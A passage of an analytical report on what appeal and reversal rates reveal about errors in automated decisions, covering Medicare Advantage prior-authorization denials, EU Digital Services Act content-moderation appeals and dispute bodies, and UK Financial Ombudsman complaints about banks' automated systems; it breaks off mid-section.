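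UnitedHealthcare received 42% of the nursing-facility appeals and reversed its denial in 99.7% of them, according to Healthcare Dive. This implies that the other 18 insurers reversed about 92% of theirs, so the high reversal rate is not due to UnitedHealthcare alone.

For inpatient rehabilitation, overturn rates ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. Unclear rules could explain some of that spread. In a review of payments to rehabilitation facilities, HHS OIG judged that 84% of the money it examined had gone to care that was not reasonable and necessary. After the facilities objected, OIG worked with CMS on another audit, *Unclear Medicare Requirements Led to Differing Interpretations of Inpatient Rehabilitation Facility Documentation* (2026). In one group of 19 claims, CMS concluded that 14 met the requirements and 5 did not, according to the full report, *Medicare Hospital Inpatient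 Rehabilitation Facility Requirements*. When officials disagree about who qualifies, an insurer's reversal is weaker evidence that the original refusal was a mistake.

Insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests for skilled nursing care for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Medicare does not pay for living in a nursing home, but it pays for a limited period of skilled care after a hospital stay, often in the same building. An insurer might reason that these patients can go back to the care they had before, which may be right for some residents and wrong for others. OIG has asked CMS to find out why the rates differ so much.

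Even a successful appeal takes time. Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*, citing the full study, reports that people who appealed a nursing-facility denial waited about six days for the decision, and 17% waited ten days or more. Many of them wait in a hospital bed, and many plans charge members for each day.

### The random audit of 2019

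Only one of these sources involved rereading a random sample of denials. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), auditors collected every denial that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. They grouped the prior authorization denials by insurer size, drew a random sample from each group, 250 in all, and dropped three that did not belong in the study.

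Specialists in Medicare's coverage rules read each of the remaining 247 files. When a case depended on medical need, a doctor read the file too. If that doctor was unsure or thought the patient needed the treatment, three doctors discussed the case, and the auditors counted the treatment as necessary only if all three agreed. A rules specialist then checked whether Medicare would have covered it.

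The auditors estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). In one case the insurer refused a $112 walking frame to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such rule, and the doctors found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. In another case, the insurer asked for records of a patient's earlier treatment that it already had on file.

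Appeals in 2019 exposed far fewer wrongful denials than the audit did. According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of denials that year and insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials appealed, which puts the minimum error rate at about 6%. The 2018 counts in a footnote to the OIG report give a similar rate, with 86,193 of 1.5 million denials (5.7%) reversed on appeal. Both rates are less than half the auditors' estimate, and treating the overturn rate as an error rate would give a figure about six times that estimate.

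Comparing 6% with 13% still overstates how many wrong denials appeals correct, because it counts every successful appeal as correcting a denial the auditors would have called wrong. The auditors measured the overlap directly and found that only 2.8% of all denials (interval 1.4% to 5.7%) both involved a request that met the coverage rules and were reversed by the insurer within three months, mostly after an appeal. That is about a fifth of the 13.3% of denials where the request met the rules.

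The 6% may be higher than the 2.8% partly because it covers all insurers for a whole year and includes late reversals, while the 2.8% comes from one week and a small sample. The 6% may also include denials that were reasonable when made but reversed after the insurer saw new evidence. If many reversals are like that, 9% is too high a lower bound on wrongful denials for 2024. The audit doesn't show how many are, but it gives some reason for caution about treating each reversal as a proven error.

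The audit has other limits. The insurers supplied the files, and the auditors could not check whether anything was missing. One doctor could confirm a denial, but it took three to find the treatment necessary, which probably lowered the estimate. However, the 13% may include denials that broke no rules, because CMS let insurers use some medical criteria of their own and its guidance was too vague for OIG to tell whether certain denials were allowed. For example, an insurer might refuse a CT scan until the patient had an X-ray, although Medicare's rules for CT scans don't require one first.

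CMS has since changed that guidance, accepting OIG's recommendation to clarify it. A rule in effect since 2024 forbids insurers to be more restrictive than traditional Medicare. No individual appeal produced a systemic correction of this kind. With this change, the 13% figure may no longer hold. Insurers refused 7.7% of requests in 2024, the rule's first year, up from 6.4% in 2023.

The clearest software errors in the audit were in a separate sample of payment denials, where the insurer refused to pay the provider for treatment already given. About 18% of these denials were wrong. Some of the errors were made by staff who overlooked a document, and others by badly programmed claims systems that applied fixed rules. One system picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physiotherapy provider and so treated it as out of network. The insurer noticed only when the auditors asked for the file, and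 it told them that the same fault may have affected 163 other claims. If the provider had appealed, it might have recovered its $108 without anyone checking the other claims.

### Why insurers reverse so many of their own denials

The independent reviewer almost always sides with the insurer. It received 165,000 appeals in 2022 and overturned the insurer's decision in 3% of them, down from 7.1% in 2016, according to the Commonwealth Fund's *More Medicare Advantage Beneficiaries Are Filing Appeals for Denied Services or Treatments*. In Medicare's separate drug plans, appeals at this second level over GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss also rarely succeeded between 2020 and 2025, according to *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals*.

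If the 2024 and 2022 rates applied to the same cases, insurers would overturn 807 of 1,000 appealed denials and send the other 193 to the external reviewer, which would overturn about 6. This estimate is rough because the reviewer also handles many disputes over dental care, office visits and other services, but it suggests that external review directly corrects very few denials. Any larger effect must come from insurers anticipating that review.

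Insurers mainly attribute their reversals to paperwork problems. AHIP, their trade association, told Healthcare Dive that many denials result from errors in what doctors submit. By this explanation, the appeal supplies the missing document, the insurer approves the care, and only weak cases reach the independent reviewer. That is consistent with insurers reversing a high share of the denials appealed to them and independent reviewers reversing a low share.

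The audit of 2019 shows that missing paperwork doesn't explain every reversed denial. In some cases the insurer had refused care for lack of documents although the file already contained enough. A woman with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a CT scan until her doctor appealed and sent more information. The auditors' doctors found that the first request had been sufficient, although the case looks like a paperwork problem in the statistics. Missing paperwork also doesn't easily explain why one insurer would reverse 14% of its rehabilitation denials and another 86%, unless insurers differ greatly in how they ask for records.

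Another explanation is that insurers concede appeals to protect their star ratings. CMS gives each plan up to five stars for quality, and higher ratings bring extra money. One of the measures is how often the independent reviewer agrees with the insurer, and CMS's *2026 Star Ratings Measures* gives it a weight of 2. In *Plaintiffs Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over its 2026 rating, the insurer SCAN argued that a rating of 4.5 stars instead of 4 would have made it eligible for about $125 million in additional rebates. The appeals measure contributes only a little to that half-star difference. Still, an insurer that expects few appeals might find it cheaper to refuse many requests and approve those that are appealed than to risk losing at independent review.

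Other insurance markets offer some evidence that automatic independent review leads insurers to overturn more of their own denials. In Medicare Advantage, where an independent reviewer automatically examines the denials an insurer maintains, the overturn rate was 67% in 2025. Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and plans sold on the federal marketplace have no such automatic review, and their rates were 47% and 43%. KFF notes that OIG has suggested automatic review may account for some of the difference. But the patients and services also differ, and UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans even without automatic review.

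Star ratings also can't easily explain the contrast between 95% for nursing facilities and 43% for rehabilitation, since the same measure covers both. Cost might explain it. A rehabilitation stay costs Medicare about $24,000 on average and a nursing-facility stay about $16,000, so reversing a refusal is more expensive for rehabilitation. Or insurers may think they are right more often about rehabilitation, given how unclear the rules are.

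A change to the Medicare Advantage star ratings will allow a better test of whether insurers have been conceding appeals to protect their ratings. CMS will drop both appeals measures from the 2029 ratings, which use data from 2027, according to Reed Smith's *CMS makes structural changes to Star Ratings system for Medicare Advantage*. From January 2027, losing before the independent reviewer will therefore no longer lower an insurer's rating. If insurers have been conceding for that reason, internal overturn rates should fall in Medicare Advantage but not in Medicaid. More cases would reach the independent reviewer, which would probably overturn a larger share of them.

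A third possibility is that the independent reviewer defers to insurers. It works from the file that the insurer sends and may be inclined to accept the insurer's reasoning. A rate of 3% could mean that the reviewer was too trusting or that insurers had already conceded every case they deserved to lose. The 2019 audit favours the second explanation. In its sample, insurers had reversed every appealed denial of care that met the coverage rules, which left no wrongful denials for the reviewer to uphold. However, the sample contained only a few such cases. A proper test for deference would require outside doctors to reread a random sample of the reviewer's decisions.

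### naviHealth and the "90% error rate"

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth works for other insurers as well as its parent. In June 2024 it processed half of all requests for skilled nursing facilities and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. naviHealth also denied 73% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68% for rehabilitation facilities, which are more expensive, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Internal teams and other contractors had lower denial rates for both.

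These comparisons don't adjust for how ill the patients were, so naviHealth may have received weaker requests. The 97% reversal rate also doesn't show that naviHealth made more mistakes than others. The client insurer decides the appeal, and if much of naviHealth's work came from UnitedHealthcare, the figure largely reflects that company's practice of reversing nearly all appealed denials. According to the senators' letter, naviHealth's denial rate for nursing home residents was nearly 50% higher than that of other Medicare Advantage insurers. This difference is harder to dismiss because it compares patients in similar circumstances.

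Senate investigators found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was introducing several kinds of automation. The timing also raises suspicion that automation contributed to the rise, but doesn't prove it. Insurers could suspend prior authorization altogether during the pandemic, so 2020 was an unusual starting point, and some of the later rise may be a return to normal practice.

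The 97% does not confirm the claim in the Minnesota lawsuit, usually known as Lokken after one of the families, that naviHealth's nH Predict model has a "90% error rate". The OIG figures concern whether a patient may enter a facility, while the lawsuit concerns how long the patient stays once the insurer has approved admission. nH Predict estimates how many days of care the patient will need, and the patients allege that the company then stops paying in line with the estimate. Software could be accurate about one of these questions and poor at the other. Both percentages are also overturn rates rather than error rates.

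Disputes about length of stay also follow a different route. The patient gets a notice that coverage is about to end and can appeal to an outside contractor called a quality improvement organisation. One such contractor, Acentra Health, reports in *Case Review Connections* that its appeals have risen by 198% since August 2019, while the number of people in Medicare grew by 10%. Most of the appeals come from skilled nursing facilities.

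*Can I Stay, or Must I Go Now?*, a small study, followed 453 admissions to a single nursing facility in 2024 and 2025. Forty-seven patients appealed against being discharged, 27 of them in Medicare Advantage and 20 in traditional Medicare, and 11 (23%) won. Patients who won typically left 8 days after first appealing, compared with 4 days for those who lost.

The 23% success rate is far below 90%, but it doesn't disprove the patients' allegation. The study covers one facility and both kinds of Medicare, and it does not identify cases in which an insurer used nH Predict. The lawsuit's figure also refers to internal appeals and appeals to administrative law judges, where the mix of cases is probably different, since patients who reach a judge have already lost at least once and continued to appeal.

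naviHealth maintains that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. If that is right, the share of denials reversed reflects decisions made by staff and should not be called the model's "error rate". The model could still strongly influence those decisions if staff seldom depart from its estimate. Appeal counts can't show how often staff depart from it, but the internal records that the judge has ordered UnitedHealth to hand over might.

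The senators' letter of July 2026 requests yearly counts of the notices UnitedHealthcare sent to end nursing-facility coverage, the patients who appealed, those who won, and the winners who then received another notice. Outsiders could use the first three counts to calculate a proven minimum error rate for length-of-stay decisions. The fourth would show whether patients who win can expect to stay or have to appeal again within days.

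### WISeR, a federal test of AI review

Traditional Medicare has rarely used prior authorization. On 1 January 2026 the government began a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) that introduces it for a short list of services in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. The list includes skin substitutes for chronic wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and devices for incontinence. According to KFF, CMS says the trial will test technologies such as artificial intelligence on services vulnerable to fraud or abuse.

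Because the trial covers only named services in six states, researchers can identify the denials it produced, which they can't do for AI-assisted denials in Medicare Advantage. Finding earlier results to compare them with will be harder. In 2022, people appealed 6.4% of prior authorization denials in traditional Medicare and won 28.7% of those appeals, which puts a floor of just under 2% on the share of denials that were wrong. But the success rate was 64% for medical equipment and 22% for certain hospital outpatient services, so the overall rate depends heavily on which services require prior authorization. Many of the trial's services may have no earlier denial rate because its requirements are new, though hospital outpatient departments have needed approval for implanted spinal nerve stimulators since 2021.

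## Social media removals and account suspensions in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives social media users two ways to challenge a platform's decisions about their posts and accounts. They can complain to the platform (Article 20) or take the dispute to a certified outside body (Article 21). People who report a post can also use both routes if the platform leaves it up. Unlike Medicare Advantage appeals, the records therefore cover posts that platforms wrongly kept as well as posts they wrongly removed.

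On the largest platforms, software makes many of these decisions without a person judging the post, and only some of that software uses machine learning. Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) describes three kinds of software. Rate limits are fixed rules that stop an account from posting or doing other things too quickly, as bots do. Matching software looks for copies of material that Meta has already found to break its rules. Machine-learning models estimate how likely a post is to break a rule, and then remove it, show it to fewer people or pass it to staff.

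### Complaints to the platform

An Article 20 complaint is a free internal review that the platform is not allowed to decide by software alone. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users contested 165 million decisions in this way over two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law, so in most reversals a platform probably changed its decision under its own rules.

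The 30% figure combines very different services. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog post that adds up the platforms' own reports, finds that platforms reversed their decisions in 39% of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025. The rate was 46% at TikTok, just under 10% at YouTube and 94% at the online shop SHEIN. Companies define complaints differently, so YouTube's low rate doesn't show that it makes fewer mistakes than TikTok. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly filing complaints it considered manifestly unfounded, which may deter others from complaining.

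Instagram's report has enough detail to compare complaints with the original decisions. The percentages below come from Meta's EU counts for January to June 2025.

| | Removed or closed | By software | Complaints, share of removals | Restored, share of complaints | Restored, share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts (excluding ads) | 14.3 million | 86% | 10% | 37% | 3.9% |
| Posts: spam | 6.8 million | 99.6% | 4% | 22% | 0.9% |
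| Posts: adult nudity | 1.7 million | 92% | 21% | 59% | 12.7% |
| Posts: hateful conduct | 1.4 million | 89% | 15% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Accounts: "account integrity" | 37.2 million | 99.4% | 23% | 34% | 7.7% |
| Accounts: all other reasons | 6.5 million | 52% | 52% | 51% | 26% |

The last column is only roughly the proven floor for each category, because some of the complaints and restorations concern decisions made before January. The 26% for accounts closed for other reasons is higher than the highest floor for Medicare Advantage, which was 17%. But some restorations may reflect new evidence, such as proof of the owner's identity, rather than a mistake.

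Meta decided half of all complaints from Facebook and Instagram users about their own posts and accounts within 0.9 hours. It doesn't report how long a person spends on each complaint.

People who had reported other users' posts succeeded much less often than people defending their own. They filed about 515,000 complaints about ordinary Instagram posts that Meta had left up, and Meta removed the post in 8% of those cases.

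### The error rates that platforms report

Meta has the records to match restored posts to automated decisions. It publishes the result as an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of items it restored after software had acted on them. The rate for Facebook and Instagram together was 4.1% in the first half of 2025. This is roughly a lower bound on the error rate, and Meta calls it only an approximate indicator of accuracy.

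For Instagram posts, the rate varied by language from 6.1% in Spanish to 21.3% in Dutch and 22.1% in Danish. All 24 official EU languages had rates above the overall 4.1%, presumably because the overall figure also includes Facebook and items with no identifiable language. Languages with fewer reviewers did not always have higher rates. Meta had 3,045 reviewers for Spanish and 23 for Danish, but Irish had no dedicated reviewers and a rate of 9.9%. Smaller languages may get worse software and less checking, but Danish speakers may also complain more often.

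Since the second half of 2025, platforms have had to report three standard measures of their software's performance. *Accuracy* is the share of all its decisions that were right. *Precision* is the share of its removals that were right, so subtracting precision from 100% gives the share of automated removals that were wrong, the equivalent of a wrongful-denial rate. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking posts that it caught. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for eight platforms, including these five:

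| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Accuracy is nearly useless here because most posts break no rules. If 10 posts in 10,000 break the rules, software that removes nothing is 99.9% accurate. Facebook can therefore report perfect accuracy while missing almost half of the posts it should catch. Taken literally, YouTube's recall means that its software catches fewer than 2 in every 1,000 rule-breaking items, so YouTube probably calculates recall differently from the other platforms.

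Instagram's precision implies that 3% of its automated removals were wrong, which is lower than the share of posts it restored in any EU language a few months earlier. Both figures can be correct if many restored posts had broken the rules, or if the two measures cover different material. Nobody outside Meta can tell, because the platforms assess the accuracy of their own software.

Meta also publishes a much smaller number in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which repeats a finding that less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram worldwide in one quarter was removed by mistake. That percentage is a share of all posts, most of which nobody ever considered removing. Since Meta counts hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, a rate just under 0.1% would still mean hundreds of millions of wrong removals. The same document reports that wrong removals more than doubled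 at one point in the last quarter of 2025.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to send a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision to a public database. Platforms must mark whether software detected the post and whether software made the decision. Ruth's appeal record had no field for whether software had refused her claim. Eight large platforms sent 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, according to Trujillo and colleagues.

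Platforms fill in the field so differently that nobody can use it to calculate how much moderation is automated. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their own reports describe extensive automated moderation. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had described the same contradiction a year earlier. X marked nearly all its decisions as made by people and recorded making them on the day of the post. Trujillo and colleagues consider this combination implausible.

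The totals in platforms' own reports don't always match those in the database. YouTube reported removing or restricting 30 million items of user content on its own initiative under its own rules, but the database has only 170,000 matching statements. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found large gaps for Instagram in earlier periods, including in the number of closed accounts. Comparing the two sources should get easier because platforms now have to use the same categories in both, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

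Even with better data entry, outsiders could not match an appeal to an automated decision, because the database leaves out the post and the user's identity to protect privacy. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested the database's format against ten questions about what a record of a decision should preserve, and concluded that nobody could tell from a statement whether the decision followed from the facts.

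Outsiders can best judge how often software's decisions are reversed by looking at categories where software makes almost all of them. Staff closed only about 240,000 of the 37.2 million Instagram accounts closed in the "account integrity" category. Even if Instagram restored all of those, it must also have restored 2.6 million accounts that software closed, about 7% of all closures by software in that category (ignoring the overlap between reporting periods).

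### Taking a dispute outside the platform

Article 21 lets users take a dispute to any of several independent bodies that national regulators have certified. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine of them in eight countries. Users pay nothing or a small fee, and the platforms pay most of the cost. A platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its ruling, and the user can still go to court.

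Users submitted 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in the second half of 2025, by Maynard's count, or about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided internally.

Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit certified in Ireland, has published more data than any other dispute body. It started with a grant from the Oversight Board Trust, which runs the body that Meta created and funded to review its moderation decisions (Tech Policy Press, 2025). The Centre now charges platforms a fee for each dispute it decides. Its income therefore depends on the number of cases, and because users choose which body to use, it has some incentive to be popular with them. But it publishes enough detail for readers to check its headline figures.

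One of the Centre's cases began in December 2025, when a photographer in Czechia complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude. The Centre asked Meta for the photo, and its reviewers considered whether the removal was consistent with Meta's rules, taking human rights into account. Both nipples were blurred, as the rules require, so the reviewers recommended restoring the photo for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026.

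Other rulings depend more on the reviewers' judgment. A French user wanted Facebook to remove a post claiming that people who don't identify as strictly male or female should see a psychiatrist. Meta had found no violation, but the Centre disagreed, relying on the stated purpose of Meta's hateful conduct policy and on the company's general principles. The ruling counts as an overturned decision, but it is closer to a disagreement about what the rules mean than to a mistake by software or staff.

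### 88% or 59%

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) covers more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were eligible, meaning the Centre had the power to hear them and enough information to proceed. By the end of March it had decided 10,285.

In 7,378 of these cases, the platform did not supply the material within 30 days, and the Centre made a default decision in the user's favour. Reviewers saw the material in the other 2,907 cases. They overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 and upheld it in 1,193.

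With defaults included, users won 9,092 of 10,285 cases, or 88%. Without them, users won 1,714 of 2,907, or 59%. Only the 59% figure is based on reviewers' assessments of the platforms' decisions, and it covers 28% of the cases. If the reviewers had seen all the material, the overturn rate could have been anywhere from 17% to 88%.

Platforms also influence the 59%, because they control which material the reviewers see. A platform that sends only the cases it expects to win will get better results than if it sent every case. The figures don't prove that platforms do this deliberately, but users filter the sample by choosing whether to appeal, and platforms filter it again by choosing what to send.

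Defaults also make trends misleading. The share of decisions that went against the platforms rose from 77% in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* (2025) to 88% in the later report, mostly because defaults grew from 52% to 72% of decisions.

The Centre's defaults probably also explain a jump in the figures for the whole EU. The European Commission reports that outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Maynard's figure for the second half is 85.5%, though it covers all large platforms. The Centre's defaults increased sharply in August 2025, when its monthly decisions rose from 110 to 818.

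### Removed posts, posts left up and suspended accounts

The 59% is an average of three very different rates:

| Dispute | Eligible disputes | Reviewed with the material | Overturned on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed the user's post | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left up a post the user reported | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended the user's account | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

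About three-quarters of the reviewed cases concerned posts that platforms had left up. The 59% therefore mostly measures how often platforms failed to remove posts, and the 52% is the relevant figure for wrongful removals.

Campaign groups submitted many of the disputes about posts that platforms left up. Three groups that monitor hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases and won 68% of them. Another organisation, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of racist comments posted on Instagram around a Champions League football match, and won all 20 of the cases that the Centre had reviewed. Groups like these look for clear violations, so their success rate is weak evidence of how often platforms wrongly leave up reported posts in general.

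That may partly explain a large gap between internal and external review. In Instagram cases about posts left up, the Centre sided with the person who reported the post 71% of the time, compared with 8% in Meta's internal reviews. Users whose posts were removed won 47% of cases at the Centre and 37% at Meta, a much smaller gap. In Medicare Advantage, by contrast, insurers reverse most of the denials appealed to them, and the independent reviewer reverses hardly any.

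If a post is still online, the Centre can often review it without the platform's help by opening the link the user supplied. About a third of its decisions on posts left up were default decisions, compared with about two-thirds for removed posts, which only the platform can still see.

Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes it received about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. When someone disputes a suspension, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. The Centre says platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the post, even though the user has given the details the platforms agreed would be enough, and sometimes send only the short description from the user's profile. Some have argued that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules,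 but the Centre disagrees.

A simpler reason may be that some suspensions have no "last post" to send, since most of the eligible ones were for breaking rules about accounts rather than about particular kinds of content. Software might, for example, close an account because it behaves like a bot or resembles one that the platform banned before. A proper review would need the signals that the software used, and platforms are likely to guard those closely because spammers could learn from them. Another explanation, from Eder and colleagues, is that some companies' internal systems are so fragmented that staff struggle to assemble the history of a single decision. Two of the organisations behind that article have an interest in the subject, since User Rights is a dispute body and Tremau sells moderation software.

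The 35% overturn rate for suspensions therefore comes from under 3% of the eligible disputes, and nobody knows how typical those are. In all the other eligible cases the Centre has finished, the user got a default decision. This is formally a win, but it contains no finding on whether the user broke the rules, and the platform can ignore it. It also can't help the user decide whether to go to court, as a reasoned ruling might. The Centre says it gets messages every week from users frustrated by the process.

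### Which posts and which people

The Centre classifies its rulings by the rule at issue, so its figures show which kinds of posts platforms misjudge but not who complained. Among categories with more than a few cases, it overturned post removals most often under the rules on restricted goods and services, which cover things like drugs, weapons and animals. It overturned 65% of the 100 removals in that category. In its first year, the Centre found that platforms had wrongly removed notices about animals for adoption and wrongly closed a Facebook group that discussed prescription drugs.

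The Centre reviewed more removals for nudity than for any other reason, 229 in all, and overturned 48% of them. One removed image showed a man checking himself for testicular cancer, which Meta's rules expressly allow. Software that recognises a naked body will often miss the medical or artistic context that makes an image acceptable, though the Centre's records don't show whether software removed this one. Platforms have also removed satire about politicians and taken down news reports for mentioning a terrorist organisation.

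Reviewers overturned 45% of 77 removals for hate speech and 70% of 1,433 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech. For decisions to leave posts up, the overturn rate was highest for TikTok (83%) and lowest for YouTube (58%). The posts left up attacked Roma people, migrants, LGBTQI+ people, Jews and Muslims, among others. Making the platforms' software stricter would remove more of these posts, but also more satire and news.

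Language seems to affect errors here too. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed cases, most of them about posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platform had never assessed. Slovak also had one of the higher automation overturn rates on Instagram, at 16.3%. Software that handles Slovak badly could produce both results by missing abuse and removing harmless posts. But digiQ chose which posts to submit, so this is weak evidence.

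In some categories, the Centre overturned fewer than half of the platforms' decisions: 31% of 310 decisions to leave up alleged misinformation, and none of 19 about restricted goods.

### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

Appeals Centre Europe still has no consistent data on what platforms do after a ruling. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the cases brought by the three groups that monitor hate speech, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. The platforms rejected the others or didn't reply.

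User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, systematically asks platforms about the final outcomes of its cases. According to Eder and colleagues, the outcome in 2025 matched its recommendation in about 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. These figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta.

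Missing material also raises the overturn rate at User Rights, though by less than at the Centre. User Rights found against the platform in 84.4% of all concluded proceedings and in 72.1% of those where it examined the substance. In disputes over restricted content where it expected the platform to send the material, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, and nearly all of those favoured the user. The 72.1% can't be compared directly with the Centre's 59% because the two bodies hear different mixes of cases.

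User Rights also lets platforms correct a decision before it issues a ruling, and 35.8% of its completed cases ended with such a correction. The share was over half for one platform and about 2% for another. Early correction may help users more than a ruling, since the platform has already acted. At CEAH, a smaller body, 16 of 165 concluded cases ended the same way.

Platforms blame part of the problem on the dispute bodies. In October 2025, a YouTube spokesperson said the Centre had "not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for sharing user data, according to Black Belt News Network (2025). YouTube and the Centre have since agreed on terms, and YouTube has sent its first material, though it maintains that the DSA's dispute rules don't cover comments. Austria's dispute body found that the platforms' complicated registration process had hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible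 cases.

HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the whole system between April 2024 and July 2025 by reporting posts as illegal, filing internal complaints and taking disputes to outside bodies. It found "serious deficiencies" in how the largest platforms had put the new rights into practice.

A dispute body can only recommend a result in the case before it, so platforms or regulators have to correct systemic errors. The Centre has sent the European Commission examples from its hate speech cases for a report on systemic risks, and the DSA lists implementing dispute bodies' decisions as one way for large platforms to reduce those risks. Germany's regulator has opened 42 proceedings under the DSA, many of them over complaint handling, reporting channels or the reasons given to users, and had closed 14 by mid-2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). The Commission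 has issued preliminary findings on how platforms handle appeals. Fines can reach 6% of a company's global revenue, according to RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). Platforms, dispute bodies and regulators are negotiating common standards, including for what a platform should hand over when someone disputes a suspension.

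## The UK Financial Ombudsman Service and automated decisions by banks and insurers

A British bank must obey a final decision of the Financial Ombudsman Service once the customer accepts it, whereas social media platforms can ignore the rulings of the EU's dispute bodies. The service resolved about 224,000 complaints in the year to March 2026 (*Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26*, 2026). If software at banks and insurers often treated people badly, complaints about it should appear among these cases.

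The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) said in February 2026 that it was receiving "very few complaints" about firms' use of AI, although a recent survey had found about three-quarters of UK firms using it. The statement was part of its evidence to the Mills Review, an inquiry into AI in consumer finance by the industry's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

### What the service can decide

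A customer has to complain to the firm first, and the firm usually has eight weeks to reply. If this doesn't resolve the complaint, an investigator at the service looks at both sides' evidence and gives an assessment. Either side can reject the assessment and ask an ombudsman for a final decision. Of the cases consumers brought themselves in 2024/25, the investigator's assessment settled 66% and an ombudsman's final decision settled 16%, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives*. Customers withdrew most of the others.

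Both stages use the "fair and reasonable" test. Ombudsmen take into account the law, the regulator's rules and guidance, codes of practice and good industry practice at the time, but they can decide differently from a court. This lets them look past small print, but it also means that two ombudsmen can reach different results on similar facts. Smith (2026) complains about this at length in *Against the Odds*. He runs a company that charges people for help with these cases, so he has a commercial interest in criticising the free service.

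A customer who dislikes the final decision can reject it and sue the firm instead. Neither side can appeal on the merits. The only other challenge is judicial review, which is hard to win, though Freshfields' *UK Court of Appeal requires FOS to reduce award* (2025) describes a firm that succeeded.

### Why so few complaints are about AI

The Financial Ombudsman Service publishes complaints by product and issue, not by whether software made the decision. In 2025/26 it received 32,900 complaints about current accounts and 22,800 about credit cards, according to its *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*. Complaints about a scam payment that a bank let through and a genuine payment that it stopped may both appear under current accounts. The service's published decisions include plenty of automated refusals, blocks and prices, but the customers mostly complained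 about the loan, payment or premium rather than the automation.

Many customers also can't tell what made the decision. When Monzo closed a man's account with two months' notice, the ombudsman found in decision *DRN-6062329* that it "didn't have to give him a reason". Someone in that position who wants to complain about an algorithm has to guess that one was involved. In its evidence to the Mills Review, the Financial Ombudsman Service asked the FCA to make clear that it expects firms to explain to both customers and the service how AI contributed to an outcome. The request suggests that firms don't yet do so reliably.

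The three-quarters figure is also less striking than it looks because it counts firms, not decisions. It would include a bank that uses AI only to sort its incoming mail. The uses that the service describes in most detail are sorting complaints, sending them to the right team and detecting a customer's mood. Some software that does make decisions, such as the statistical scorecards lenders have used for decades, may not be AI in the sense the survey meant.

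The remaining explanation, and the most favourable to the firms, is that their software seldom goes wrong. A low number of complaints can't show this, for the reasons that apply to any appeal record. We can learn more from the ombudsman's individual decisions about what happens when the software does go wrong.

### Four decisions

On 1 October 2025, Kroo Bank's security system flagged a standing order that a customer had been paying for some time to another account in his own name. The system restricted his whole account from 3.20am until 5.07pm, by which time he had confirmed that the payment was genuine. Other payments due that day failed too, and he had to make eleven by hand. Kroo pointed to terms that let it check payments and gave him £40 as a goodwill gesture.

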